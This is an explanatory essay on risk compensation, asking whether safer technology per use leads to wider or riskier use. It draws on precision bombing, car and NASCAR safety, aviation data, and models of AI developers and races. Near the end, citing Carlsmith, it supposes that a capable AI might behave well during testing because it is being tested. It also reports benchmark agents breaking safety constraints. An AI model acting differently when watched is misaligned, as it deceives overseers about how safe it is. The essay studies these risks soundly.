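# Does making AI systems safer per use lead to riskier and wider deployment?

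## Harm per use and total harm

When engineers make a technology safer, people may use it more, or use it in more dangerous places, and so lose some of the added safety. Injury researchers call this risk compensation. Hedlund, in a lecture at an injury prevention conference, described it as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions.

A precision-guided bomb, which steers itself to a chosen point using a laser, satellite signal or other sensor, kills fewer bystanders per strike than an unguided bomb aimed at the same building. Its accuracy also allows commanders to order strikes on city buildings that were off limits when a bomb might land two streets away. Whether the city's residents end up safer depends on how many of these additional strikes commanders order. The same question arises with artificial intelligence. Developers train, filter and test their systems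 to reduce the average harm per use, and companies, hospitals and armies then decide how much to let those systems do.

Per-use harm is the expected harm from one use of a technology, such as one strike, one mile driven, or one task given to an AI system. Total harm is the harm from all uses over a stated period and population. It depends on per-use harm and on exposure, meaning how much people use the technology and in which settings. Risk compensation occurs when a safety improvement leads people to use the technology more or take more risks, offsetting some of the improvement's benefit. If this raises total harm above its level before the improvement, the result is called backfire.

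A safety gain can increase use only where there is restraint, meaning use that people forgo because of safety concerns and would take up if the concerns eased. Armies practice restraint through written procedures. A former US battalion commander writes in the defense magazine War on the Rocks that the military forecasts the harm to civilians before a strike (a collateral damage estimate) and lets the strike proceed only if the forecast stays below an authorized threshold. According to this account, commanders in Iraq frequently called strikes off. Suppose the casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or cannot go ahead, is one. A strike expected to kill two civilians would exceed it, but if the commander had a bomb that reduced the expected deaths to 0.5, the strike would pass under the same rule.

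### The arithmetic

Total harm is a sum over settings. If n is the number of uses in a setting and h the per-use harm there, then

total harm = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃ + …

When an AI system is used in a single setting, total harm is the number of uses times the harm per use, so it falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the one by which harm per use falls. For example, if harm per use falls to a quarter, total harm falls only if use grows less than fourfold.

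When a system is used in several settings, total harm depends on where its use grows. In an invented air campaign of 1,000 strikes, 900 hit open country and kill an average of 0.1 civilians each, and 100 hit cities and kill an average of 2 each, for 90 + 200 = 290 civilian deaths. A new weapon then cuts both rates by three quarters, to 0.025 and 0.5 deaths per strike.

| | Open-country strikes | City strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
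|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapon | 900 | 100 | 290 | 0.29 |
| New weapon, same use | 900 | 100 | 72.5 | 0.07 |
| New weapon, break-even | 900 | 535 | 290 | 0.20 |
| New weapon, wider use | 900 | 700 | 372.5 | 0.23 |

If city strikes rise to 700, the campaign kills 82.5 more people than before, even though deaths per strike have fallen. Total deaths return to the original 290 at 535 city strikes. The fourfold gain in safety would by itself allow only 400. The new weapon also spares 67.5 people in open country, which offsets the deaths from another 135 city strikes at half a death each. Had all the growth gone to open country instead, the air force could have carried out 9,600 strikes there before deaths returned to 290.

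The average can also make a safer weapon look more dangerous. If the total stays at 1,000 strikes but 900 of them are in cities, deaths per strike rise from 0.29 to 0.45, even though the weapon is four times safer everywhere it is used.

Researchers in two fields measure the offset with a single number. For road safety, Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change that engineers would expect if nobody altered their behavior. At f = 0 users keep the whole gain, at −1 they cancel it, and below −1 the measure makes things worse. Energy economists use the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that extra use takes back. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of a better air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. Its owner's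 response adds 1, so the rebound is 10 percent. For a gain in safety, f is the rebound with a minus sign. In the invented campaign, the weapon should have saved 217.5 lives, but the 600 added city strikes killed 300 people, so the rebound is 138 percent and f is about −1.4.

Arithmetic shows only that backfire is possible, and Gillingham and colleagues found little support for it in energy use. Evans placed laws that make drivers wear seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means almost no offset and possibly a small bonus. A study of painted pedestrian crossings is at the other end of the same survey. Over five years, cars hit 177 people in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. The risk per pedestrian was about twice as high in the painted crosswalks, which implies that the rest of the gap came from nearly three times as much foot traffic. Evans attributes the higher risk to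 the paint giving pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behavior didn't justify.

All of these figures depend on which harms one counts. Deaths are the usual measure for weapons, but they leave out much of the harm. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that drone strikes drive people from their homes even when they kill no civilians.

### More uses, riskier settings, larger failures

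Total harm can climb after a safety improvement through more uses, through riskier settings, or through larger failures when failures come.

The most obvious way for total harm to rise while harm per use falls is through more uses, but not every added use is risk compensation. The military writer Amos Fox argues that precise strikes often hit the target without achieving the purpose, so the attacker has to strike again. *Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?*, published in The National Interest, gives a hypothetical version of this argument in which five precise strikes that kill one civilian each do more harm than one conventional strike that kills two and achieves the purpose. The attacker in this example strikes more often because the weapon needs more tries, without having become bolder. By contrast, the defense analyst Carl Conetta, otherwise a severe critic of precision bombing,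 estimates that destroying a target may now take 2 percent as many weapons as in the Vietnam era (Conetta 2017). Counts of bombs, strikes and targets destroyed can therefore give different trends for "use," so a claim about per-use harm means little unless its author specifies which count it relies on.

Accuracy moves the center of a bomb's blast without shrinking it, so the setting of a strike matters a great deal. By Conetta's figures, a 2,000-pound bomb destroys or severely damages nearly everything within 35 meters, and a 500-pound bomb does so within 20. Even a perfect hit on a residential street therefore reaches the neighbors, while the same hit in a field may reach only the target. Conetta argues that air forces "spend down" their improved safety by attacking less safe targets. His evidence is a list of mistaken strikes on crowded places that he thinks nobody would have attempted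 without undue confidence in precision. His reading of these cases is plausible, but the list doesn't show how many such strikes there would have been without that confidence.

The third channel is harder to see in ordinary records because the losses come rarely and all at once. Levees are the standard example. A study reported by UC Davis found that the Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. However, up to a third of the homes behind it faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without it, because levee failures are catastrophic. The system can also push up to eight feet of extra water onto Hannibal, Missouri. Conetta sees a similar effect in war, when precise bombing quickly brings down a whole government and its infrastructure, and the resulting chaos kills far more people than the bombs did.

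### Who bears the harm

People often confuse risk compensation with moral hazard, an older idea from insurance. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard* quotes the economist Paul Krugman's definition, in which one person decides how much risk to take and someone else bears the loss if things go badly. According to *The Morals of Moral Hazard* (McCaffrey, 2016), the economist Frank Knight described the problem even more broadly in 1921, as arising wherever one person takes on the consequences of another's decisions.

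Risk compensation can involve just one person, such as a driver who goes faster after getting better brakes. In moral hazard, someone else bears some of the risk, as an insurer does when a homeowner with fire insurance grows careless with candles. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, prefer the term "risk compensation" when the same decision-maker adopts the protection and then takes the added risk. Real cases can have features of both. The faster driver also endangers cyclists and pedestrians, as Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out.

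Guided bombs used in cities may also involve both moral hazard and risk compensation. The moral hazard already existed with unguided bombs, because the commander decided and the residents died. Guided bombs may add risk compensation if more strikes now pass the commander's rules.

The distinction matters in practice because people who bear their own risks have a reason to limit them. Lin (2013), reviewing the evidence on moral hazard for a study of climate engineering, notes that in some studies insured drivers change their behavior only modestly, which researchers attribute to the fact that money cannot make up for a serious injury. Institutions can also create a reason to limit risk. Actual workplace injury rates do not reliably rise with insurance coverage, and researchers credit the higher premiums charged to employers with bad safety records. An army, or a company whose AI system can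 injure strangers, cannot itself be physically injured, so law, liability or politics has to give it a reason to limit the risk.

### Compared with what

People who disagree about whether precise weapons save civilians are often comparing them with different alternatives. At its widest, the invented campaign has 1,600 strikes and 372.5 deaths. The same strikes with older weapons would have killed 1,490 people, so the new weapon saved more than 1,100. But the campaign caused 82.5 more deaths than the previous one, which caused 290, and 372.5 more than no campaign at all.

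An article in Armed Forces Journal compares modern air campaigns with previous ones and argues that deaths from air attack have fallen dramatically since the Second World War, largely because of precision-guided munitions. The fall may be real, but the wars changed along with the weapons, and few later air campaigns resembled the bombing of Dresden or Tokyo. Comparing a campaign with no campaign can mislead too, if it assumes that nobody dies without the strike. An armed group left alone may go on killing, and another essay in War on the Rocks complains that decisions on drone strikes include no formal appraisal of the civilian deaths likely if the strike does *not* take place. However, the people best placed to estimate those deaths are usually the ones who want to strike.

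The right baseline depends on what would have happened without the precise bomb. If the commander would have bombed the cities anyway, the fair comparison is bombing them with older weapons, and the precise bomb saved many lives. If the war would never have started, the fair comparison is no campaign. If the commander would have fought much as before, sparing most city targets, the fair comparison is the previous campaign, and the result is backfire. Casualty records don't show how much the commander would have held back, so they can't establish which baseline is right.

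Growth in use after a safety improvement does not prove that safety caused it. Gillingham and colleagues separate a pure gain in efficiency from one that comes with other changes in the product, and warn that mixing the two exaggerates the rebound. Guided bombs spare bystanders, but they also destroy a target with perhaps an eighth of the aircraft, which is a separate reason to use them. New AI models likewise tend to be more capable as well as safer. A fall in harm per use also does not prove that better technology caused it, because rules can reduce harm without any new hardware. According to The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Saudi and Emirati aircraft hit narrower, more clearly military targets in Syria, under American targeting rules, than they did in Yemen.

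### Safer per use for an AI system

One use of an AI system may be an answer, a conversation or a whole task. Its expected harm is the chance of each kind of failure times the damage that failure does, added up over all kinds of failure. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that operate a computer, measures part of this by adding hazards to tasks that an agent could already complete. The agent finished safely in 62.2 percent of runs. In the other 37.8 percent it reached the goal but broke at least one safety constraint. Adding a guardrail, a check that can step in before an action, helped only a little. If a better safeguard halved the unsafe share, doubling the number of similar tasks given to agents would bring the number of unsafe runs back to its original level.

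The weak point is the assumption that uses remain of the same kind. An owner who trusts an agent more may also give it access to the company's payment system, and a test on a fixed set of tasks cannot measure the effect of that change. In the model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), firms give more capable AI more authority, so a security breach does more damage. Firms in the model can also deploy less AI when their controls lag behind. The model concerns capability rather than safety, but in it, authority changes the harm a failure does without changing how often failures occur.

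An increase in total harm can still be worth accepting. Gillingham and colleagues argue, in the case of energy, that people who run a better air conditioner for longer benefit from it, and society loses only if the harm to others exceeds that benefit. A hospital that extends a safer diagnostic system from 1,000 patients to 10,000 may make more wrong diagnoses in total and still save lives, if the added patients would otherwise have waited months for a doctor. Residents near a bombed building seldom get a comparable share of the benefit, so extra strikes have to be justified by the harm they prevent elsewhere. It is also usually possible to adopt an improvement and limit its offset. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), writing about climate technology in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, argue that such an offset does not settle whether to go ahead, because governments can add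 policies that shrink it. In the invented campaign, for example, an air force that adopts the new weapon and keeps the old limit of 100 city strikes ends with 72.5 deaths.

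## When people spend a safety gain on more risk

To calculate total harm, we assumed a given growth in use. Predicting that growth requires knowing what users want from a technology and how much of it they give up for safety. The economist Philip Trammell modeled this choice for an imaginary AI developer in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). He uses AI only as an example and writes that he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small in AI. The same few lines of algebra would apply to anyone who uses something both valuable and dangerous.

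### One developer's choice

The developer deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe, here one that wipes people out, or proves safe. S stands for the amount of safety work behind the system. C stands for how capable the system is, how widely the developer deploys it, or both. The chance that people survive is

survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−x) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks toward zero as x grows. If the developer deploys nothing, C is zero and survival is certain. Each unit of C adds risk, and safety work makes each unit less risky. C/S is therefore use multiplied by per-use harm, with C as the use and 1/S as the harm per unit.

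If people survive, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer. Here k is the value of life without the technology, on a scale that puts the catastrophe at zero. Trammell chooses the units of C so that each one is worth as much as the last. The developer has to decide before it knows whether the system is safe, so it maximizes the expected value:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

One small step up in C raises the value of surviving at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer gains by going further until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S, or

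C = S − k

When S is smaller than k, even the first unit of capability costs more in risk than it adds in value, and the developer deploys nothing. Above that point, putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks and survival falls. When k = 10, the developer stays out at S = 10, and survival is 1. At S = 20 it chooses C = 10, and survival is 0.61. At S = 40 it chooses C = 30, and survival is 0.47. More safety work lowers survival further, toward a floor of about 0.37.

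When S rises from 20 to 40, safety work has doubled and each unit of C is half as dangerous. The developer could double C and run the same risk as before, but it triples C instead. Under the rule C + k = S, the sum of C and k has to double from 20 to 40, and because k stays at 10, C rises from 10 to 30. Risk, measured as C/S, would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 if the developer had left C alone. It rises to 0.75 instead, which is a rebound of 200 percent.

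The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. If the developer thinks life without AI is no better than the catastrophe, k is zero, C equals S, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, safety work raises survival. With k = −10, for example, survival rises from 0.22 to 0.29 as S goes from 20 to 40. Trammell presumes that k is typically positive. A developer that is content with the world as it is has been holding back, so it has room to go further when the danger eases.

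By its own reckoning, the developer in this model does better at each step, since the expected value rises from 10 to 12.1 and then to 18.9. It accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability because safety work has reduced how much survival it must give up for each gain in capability. Trammell compares safety work to a government program that improves carrot farming. Carrots get cheaper, and a shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as near substitutes may end up buying fewer potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. The developer's trade is bad for everyone else if it collects most of the value of C while everyone shares the catastrophe.

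### When survival recovers

The developer in the model can always find more value in more capability. Real users run out of things to gain. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on C, the level that the developer would choose if safety were no concern. With k = 10 and a ceiling of 30, the choices look like this:

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival without a ceiling | C with a ceiling of 30 | Survival with a ceiling of 30 |
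|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.61 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.43 | 30 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.41 | 30 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 290 | 0.38 | 30 | 0.90 |

Survival falls until the developer reaches the ceiling at S = 40. After that, the developer cannot increase its use of the technology, so all further safety gains go to survival. Survival therefore follows a U-shape. It is high when the technology is too dangerous to use, low when it is just safe enough to use heavily, and high again when it is very safe. Safety work has to triple, from 20 to 60, for survival to get back to 0.61. Survival never quite returns to its starting value of 1, because at the start the technology was not used at all.

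Trammell would expect backfire under two conditions. Life without the technology has to be better than the disaster, and current use has to be far below the level people would choose if they had no safety worries. The second condition, which is the restraint defined earlier, matters more. He illustrates it with heroin, which fewer people use than alcohol largely because it is so dangerous. If chemists made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks, more people might eventually take it than now drink, and it would kill more people than it does today. This problem would not arise with a drug already taken by nearly everyone who wanted it.

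The ceiling makes the turn at S = 40 sharper than it would be in reality. Trammell acknowledges this. He expects that making planes 1 percent safer would lead to a little more flying or a little more carelessness, but nowhere near 1 percent more. The survival formula also matters more than he suggests when he writes that his results hold if survival is S/(C + S) instead of the exponential. With that formula, and k still at 10, the developer wants no capability while S is below 10 and as much as it can get once S is above 10. If the ceiling is 30, survival drops suddenly from 1 to 0.25 at S = 10, then rises with further safety work, reaching 0.77 at S = 100. Both formulas produce a middle range of S where survival is low, but the location and length of that range differ, and nobody knows the right formula for a real technology.

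The reason safety work can encourage a developer to choose more capability does seem to carry over. At C = 0 there is no risk to remove, so any improvement must help more at some higher level of use than at zero. That difference gives the developer a reason to move to a higher level. An improvement that helped mainly at modest levels of use, and hardly at all at extreme ones, would have a much weaker effect.

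Trammell makes three other simplifying assumptions. He has outsiders do the safety work first and the developer respond afterward. If the developer instead committed to C before the safety work arrived, it could not respond, and the whole safety gain would remain. Real cases fall between the two, since companies take time to adjust and the world is safer until they do. He also leaves out the chance that a developer cuts its own safety spending because others are doing the work, which would be a separate loss. And he assumes that the developer judges the risk correctly. If it always overestimated the amount of safety work by a factor of two, it would choose C = 2S − k. At S = 20, C would be 30 instead of 10, and survival would drop from 0.61 to 0.22. The model also gives the catastrophe a fixed size, so it cannot represent the argument in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) that safety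 measures postpone the first failure until the system is powerful enough to make it worse.

### Rivals

A lone developer compares capability with survival. A developer with competitors also has to think about losing, and this makes capability worth more.

Robert Trager and four colleagues describe this in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation (2022) turned into an interactive web app. In the model, each company has a curve showing the best performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a company can either keep its performance the same and be safer, or trade the added safety for better performance and a better chance of beating its rivals. When every company chooses better performance, competition can erase the whole safety benefit, leaving the systems on the market as risky as before.

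The model has a similar ceiling on performance, beyond which further improvement costs too much to be practical. Companies that care little about safety are already at this ceiling, so they can only use a safety gain to become safer. Companies that care more operate below it. They spend a small gain on performance, and total safety starts to rise only when larger gains make safety so cheap that these companies reach the ceiling. Modeling Cooperation accepts the awkward implication that safety research may do the most good in an industry that doesn't care about safety.

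In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety improvement can even leave total risk higher than before, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Trammell's formula also assumes that improvements work at every level, since doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk however high C already is. So the caveat counts against his stronger result too, at least where safety methods stop working on the most capable systems. However, Modeling Cooperation's model holds the performance boundary fixed. If safer systems encourage researchers to push it outward, some risk compensation returns even for companies that were already at the boundary.

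In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe ask when states, rather than companies, will deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the lagging state is close behind, it gambles on the risky technology to get ahead, and the risk to everyone falls if it catches up. The paper's finding on safety, like Trammell's, applies when there is restraint. When states are *not* using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance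 greatly improves the odds of winning.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, argues that rivals need not expect each other to rush ahead. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the first country has good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and leading the world may not be worth that. Both countries can then hold back without a treaty, each because the other does. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

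Carlsmith doesn't discuss how a safety improvement would affect such a standoff, but we can work it out from his numbers. Suppose, with invented values, that the first country values a world it leads at 100, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. While its rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it holds back. If safety researchers cut the extinction risk of rushing from 50 to 30 percent, rushing is worth 70, so the country rushes and humanity's risk of extinction rises from 10 to 30 percent. Even if the same research also cut the risk of going slowly from 10 to 6 percent, holding back would be worth only 65.8, and the country would still rush. Here, too, a moderate improvement does harm, but a much larger one that cut the risk of rushing to 5 percent would leave people safer than they were at the outset, even though the country would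 still rush.

In other models, rivals are already racing at nearly full speed, and safety effort helps less than one would hope. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Requiring every lab to raise the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. A common rule on how much computing power each lab uses for capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent.

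A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, also finds that firms spend a larger share of their resources on speed and a smaller share on safety as more of them enter the race. In its model, however, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors slow down too, which is the opposite of risk compensation. They slow down because the commitment makes speed less urgent for them, whereas a better safety technique that every firm can use makes it less risky for all of them to move fast.

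All of this is theory, and people in a race may not respond to risk the way the equations require. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

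The researchers had predicted that players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent would behave more safely than players facing 60 percent, but they found no difference. Cutting the maximum risk by a third therefore did not produce the riskier play that risk compensation would predict. The players' appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. Instead, players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, though the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Unsafe play was more common in the 10 percent group, so a very large drop in danger may have had some effect, but that difference was not statistically significant after the first round.

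This fits the idea of the performance boundary fairly well, since many players chose the unsafe option even at 90 percent and so had little caution left to give up. But the game is a weak test of the models. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas the disaster in the models harms everyone, and playing a few rounds for money is very different from running an AI company.

### Cars, stock cars and airliners

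The best-known measurement comes from American roads. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the effect on traffic deaths. David Henderson recounts on Econlib (2023) that Peltzman found deaths among people inside cars fell, deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, and total deaths did not fall. On Evans's scale that is an f of −1, a complete offset. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash.

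The pattern could have arisen because drivers shifted the danger to people outside cars, or because more people took up motorcycling in those years for unrelated reasons. Any such estimate depends on a forecast of how many people would have died without the new rules, and a modest error in that forecast can make a large benefit look like none.

Later studies have mostly not found an offset that large. Trammell, who takes risk compensation seriously, acknowledges that many studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or none. Evans's estimate for seat belt laws was also close to zero. Slate's *The insidious idea about "safety" that keeps putting us in danger* goes further and says that the idea, when tested, usually gives ambiguous results or "fails spectacularly." That is too sweeping, given the painted crosswalks in Evans's survey, but it describes the research on ordinary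 driving more accurately than Peltzman's complete offset does.

Trammell gives two reasons not to drop the idea. The first is an old thought experiment, often credited to the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a spike on the steering wheel points at the driver's chest. Everybody would surely drive more carefully. This shows that drivers respond to danger, but not how much they respond to a padded instrument panel. The second reason is that the response may be slow. Drivers need years to learn that cars have become safer, for instance by noticing that fewer of their friends get hurt, and governments may take just as long to raise a speed limit. A study that compares the year before a rule with the year after would miss both responses. But over a longer period other things on the roads change too, which makes a slow response hard to detect or rule out.

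There is evidence of smaller adjustments. Henderson mentions studies finding that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. He also recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour in the early 1990s when his young daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 while she did it. Henderson explains the effect with the law of demand, reasoning that people drive more riskily when doing so becomes less dangerous. But the law doesn't determine how much more risk they will take, or imply that it will cancel the whole safety gain. Henderson adds that the drivers benefited, since driving faster saves time.

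Trammell thinks the evidence for a large effect is strongest in car racing. He cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock car series, one by Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit in 2007 and one by Adam Pope and Robert Tollison in 2010. Pope and Tollison studied the rule that made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint, which keeps the head from snapping forward in a crash. In the passage Henderson quotes, they report that the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race.

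A racing driver is an almost pure case of Trammell's developer. Going slightly faster can decide who wins, so fear of injury keeps drivers much slower and less aggressive than they would otherwise be. A head restraint that removes this fear leads them to drive considerably faster and more aggressively. Yet the drivers kept most of their safety gain. More cars crashed, but hardly any drivers were badly hurt, so the head-restraint rule would look like a failure judged by crashes but a great success judged by driver injuries. Other people near the track faced the extra crashes without the restraint's protection.

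At the other extreme, Trammell argues that aviation has gone through the whole U. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, nobody would board them and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, with little sign of an offset. Only the right side of that U needs data to support it, since people who stay on the ground don't die in plane crashes.

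IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Flights would have had to grow by 60 percent between those periods to bring the number of fatal accidents back to where it was, and they did nothing of the kind. The yearly figures come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), and the last column follows from them by division:

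| Period | Flights (millions a year) | Fatal accidents a year | Deaths on board a year | Deaths per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.1 | 1 | 72 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 37.9 | 7 | 244 | 6.4 |
| 2025 | 38.7 | 8 | 394 | 10.2 |
| 2021–2025 average | 34.5 | 6 | 198 | 5.7 |
| 2016–2025 average | 36.9 | 7 | 208 | 5.6 |

The fivefold rise in deaths per flight from 2023 to 2025 has little to do with anyone's behavior. Two crashes, one in Ahmedabad and one in Washington, accounted for 305 of the 394 deaths on board in 2025. Another 35 people died on the ground or in other aircraft, for a total of 429. Accidents are so few that the crash of one full airliner can outweigh a decade of improvement, so the number of fatal accidents is a steadier measure than the number of deaths.

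Even so, aviation's safety record looks less impressive when measured by deaths per flight than by the accident rate. The table's two averages imply that about 218 people a year died on board in 2016–2020, on some 39 million flights a year, or 5.5 deaths per million flights. The figure for the next five years is 5.7. Fatal accidents are rarer than in the early 2010s, but deaths per flight have barely changed over the past ten years. Because the pandemic sharply reduced flying in the middle of the period, total flights are little evidence of whether safer planes encourage more flying. But the industry, now busy and much safer, has not moved back toward its old number of fatal accidents.

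Trammell's explanation is that airlines and passengers have little to gain from taking more risk. Flying as recklessly as possible would save a traveler a little money on the ticket and a few minutes of safety video. Governments and airlines also do a lot to keep flying safe. In 2025, carriers on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other carriers, although the others mostly fly smaller turboprop planes, which have more accidents anyway. Because inspectors can ground an aircraft, aviation doesn't clearly show what people do with added safety when nobody stops them.

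### Holding back, or not

Ordinary driving, racing and flying roughly fit the theory, with the largest response where users had the most to gain from taking risks. There are only three cases, and Trammell chose them knowing their outcomes. Still, they suggest that one has to find out how much people are holding back from taking risks before worrying about how much more risk they will take after a safety gain.

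A commenter on Trammell's post used this point to argue against applying the theory to AI. In the commenter's view, nobody was showing meaningful restraint at the time, and perhaps nobody ever would, in which case the world might continue at full speed until it reached either a triumph or a disaster. Greater risk-taking would then not offset safety gains, and safety work would simply be good. The commenter added that even in a world of restraint, the most dangerous developer would be the one that most underestimated the risk. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it would make that developer more cautious while making others more comfortable.

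Trammell largely agreed about the present. In 2024, he wrote, even the most advanced AI systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were not keeping developers far below the level of capability they could reach. He suggested one possible exception: training models on human ratings of their answers makes them more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But his main reply concerned the future. If developers come to believe that a system could bring utopia if it works and catastrophe if it doesn't, they will have a great deal to gain from deploying it and a strong reason to hold back. Those are the conditions for a large response to a safety gain. He readily accepted the commenter's other point, that safety research that mainly reveals how dangerous a system is does not reduce the risk of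 adding capability, and may make that risk look greater.

So the two differ mostly over timing, and the answer depends on whether developers are holding systems back for safety reasons, which can be checked. If the objection is right and developers show no restraint, safety work keeps its full benefit, but only because they are already taking every risk that benefits them.

Carlsmith made the more hopeful case for restraint in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He points out that people may limit their use of a technology to suit how safe it is, so one that is hard to make safe won't necessarily be widely used in unsafe ways. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would see empty airports rather than frequent crashes. If nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right goals, we should expect companies to struggle to sell them, rather than lots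 of robots killing people's cats. Self-driving cars will probably be very safe by the time they are common, perhaps safer than they needed to be to improve on the human drivers they could have replaced earlier. Developers also stand to lose money from accidents. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in canceled orders.

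It is reassuring that people avoid dangerous technology, but the same behavior leads to risk compensation. People who won't fly on unsafe planes start flying when the planes get safer. Anyone who counts on users and companies to hold back from unsafe AI should also expect them to use more of it as it gets safer, and so should expect a safety improvement to reduce harm by less than it would if use stayed at today's level.

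Carlsmith himself doubts that the adjustment will work well enough for the most capable AI. A developer weighs its own losses from a catastrophe, which are a tiny fraction of the total, and competition can push it to accept risks it would otherwise refuse. As more developers become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless or overconfident. A capable system with goals of its own might also behave well during testing because it is being tested, leading the developer to use it as if it were safer than it is. Carlsmith doesn't think any of this is inevitable. He notes that drug companies compete fiercely to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulators, courts and customers have raised the minimum standard.

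## How accurate weapons opened city targets to attack

Military restraint is easier to study than the caution of drivers or AI developers because the military's procedure for approving strikes is written down, so a reader can work out when a more accurate bomb would make a forbidden strike permissible.

### From proposal to approval

The most detailed public description of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction to US forces. The Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) covers the steps around it. The Pentagon has since revised the method and keeps the newer version classified.

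Suppose an officer proposes to bomb an enemy headquarters on a street of apartment buildings. Intelligence agencies check the building's identity, function and exact location, and they vote on the proposal. Planners and lawyers then ask whether destroying it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the laws of war. They also consult the no-strike list, which names places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and refugee camps. Listed places are generally protected unless the enemy is using them to fight.

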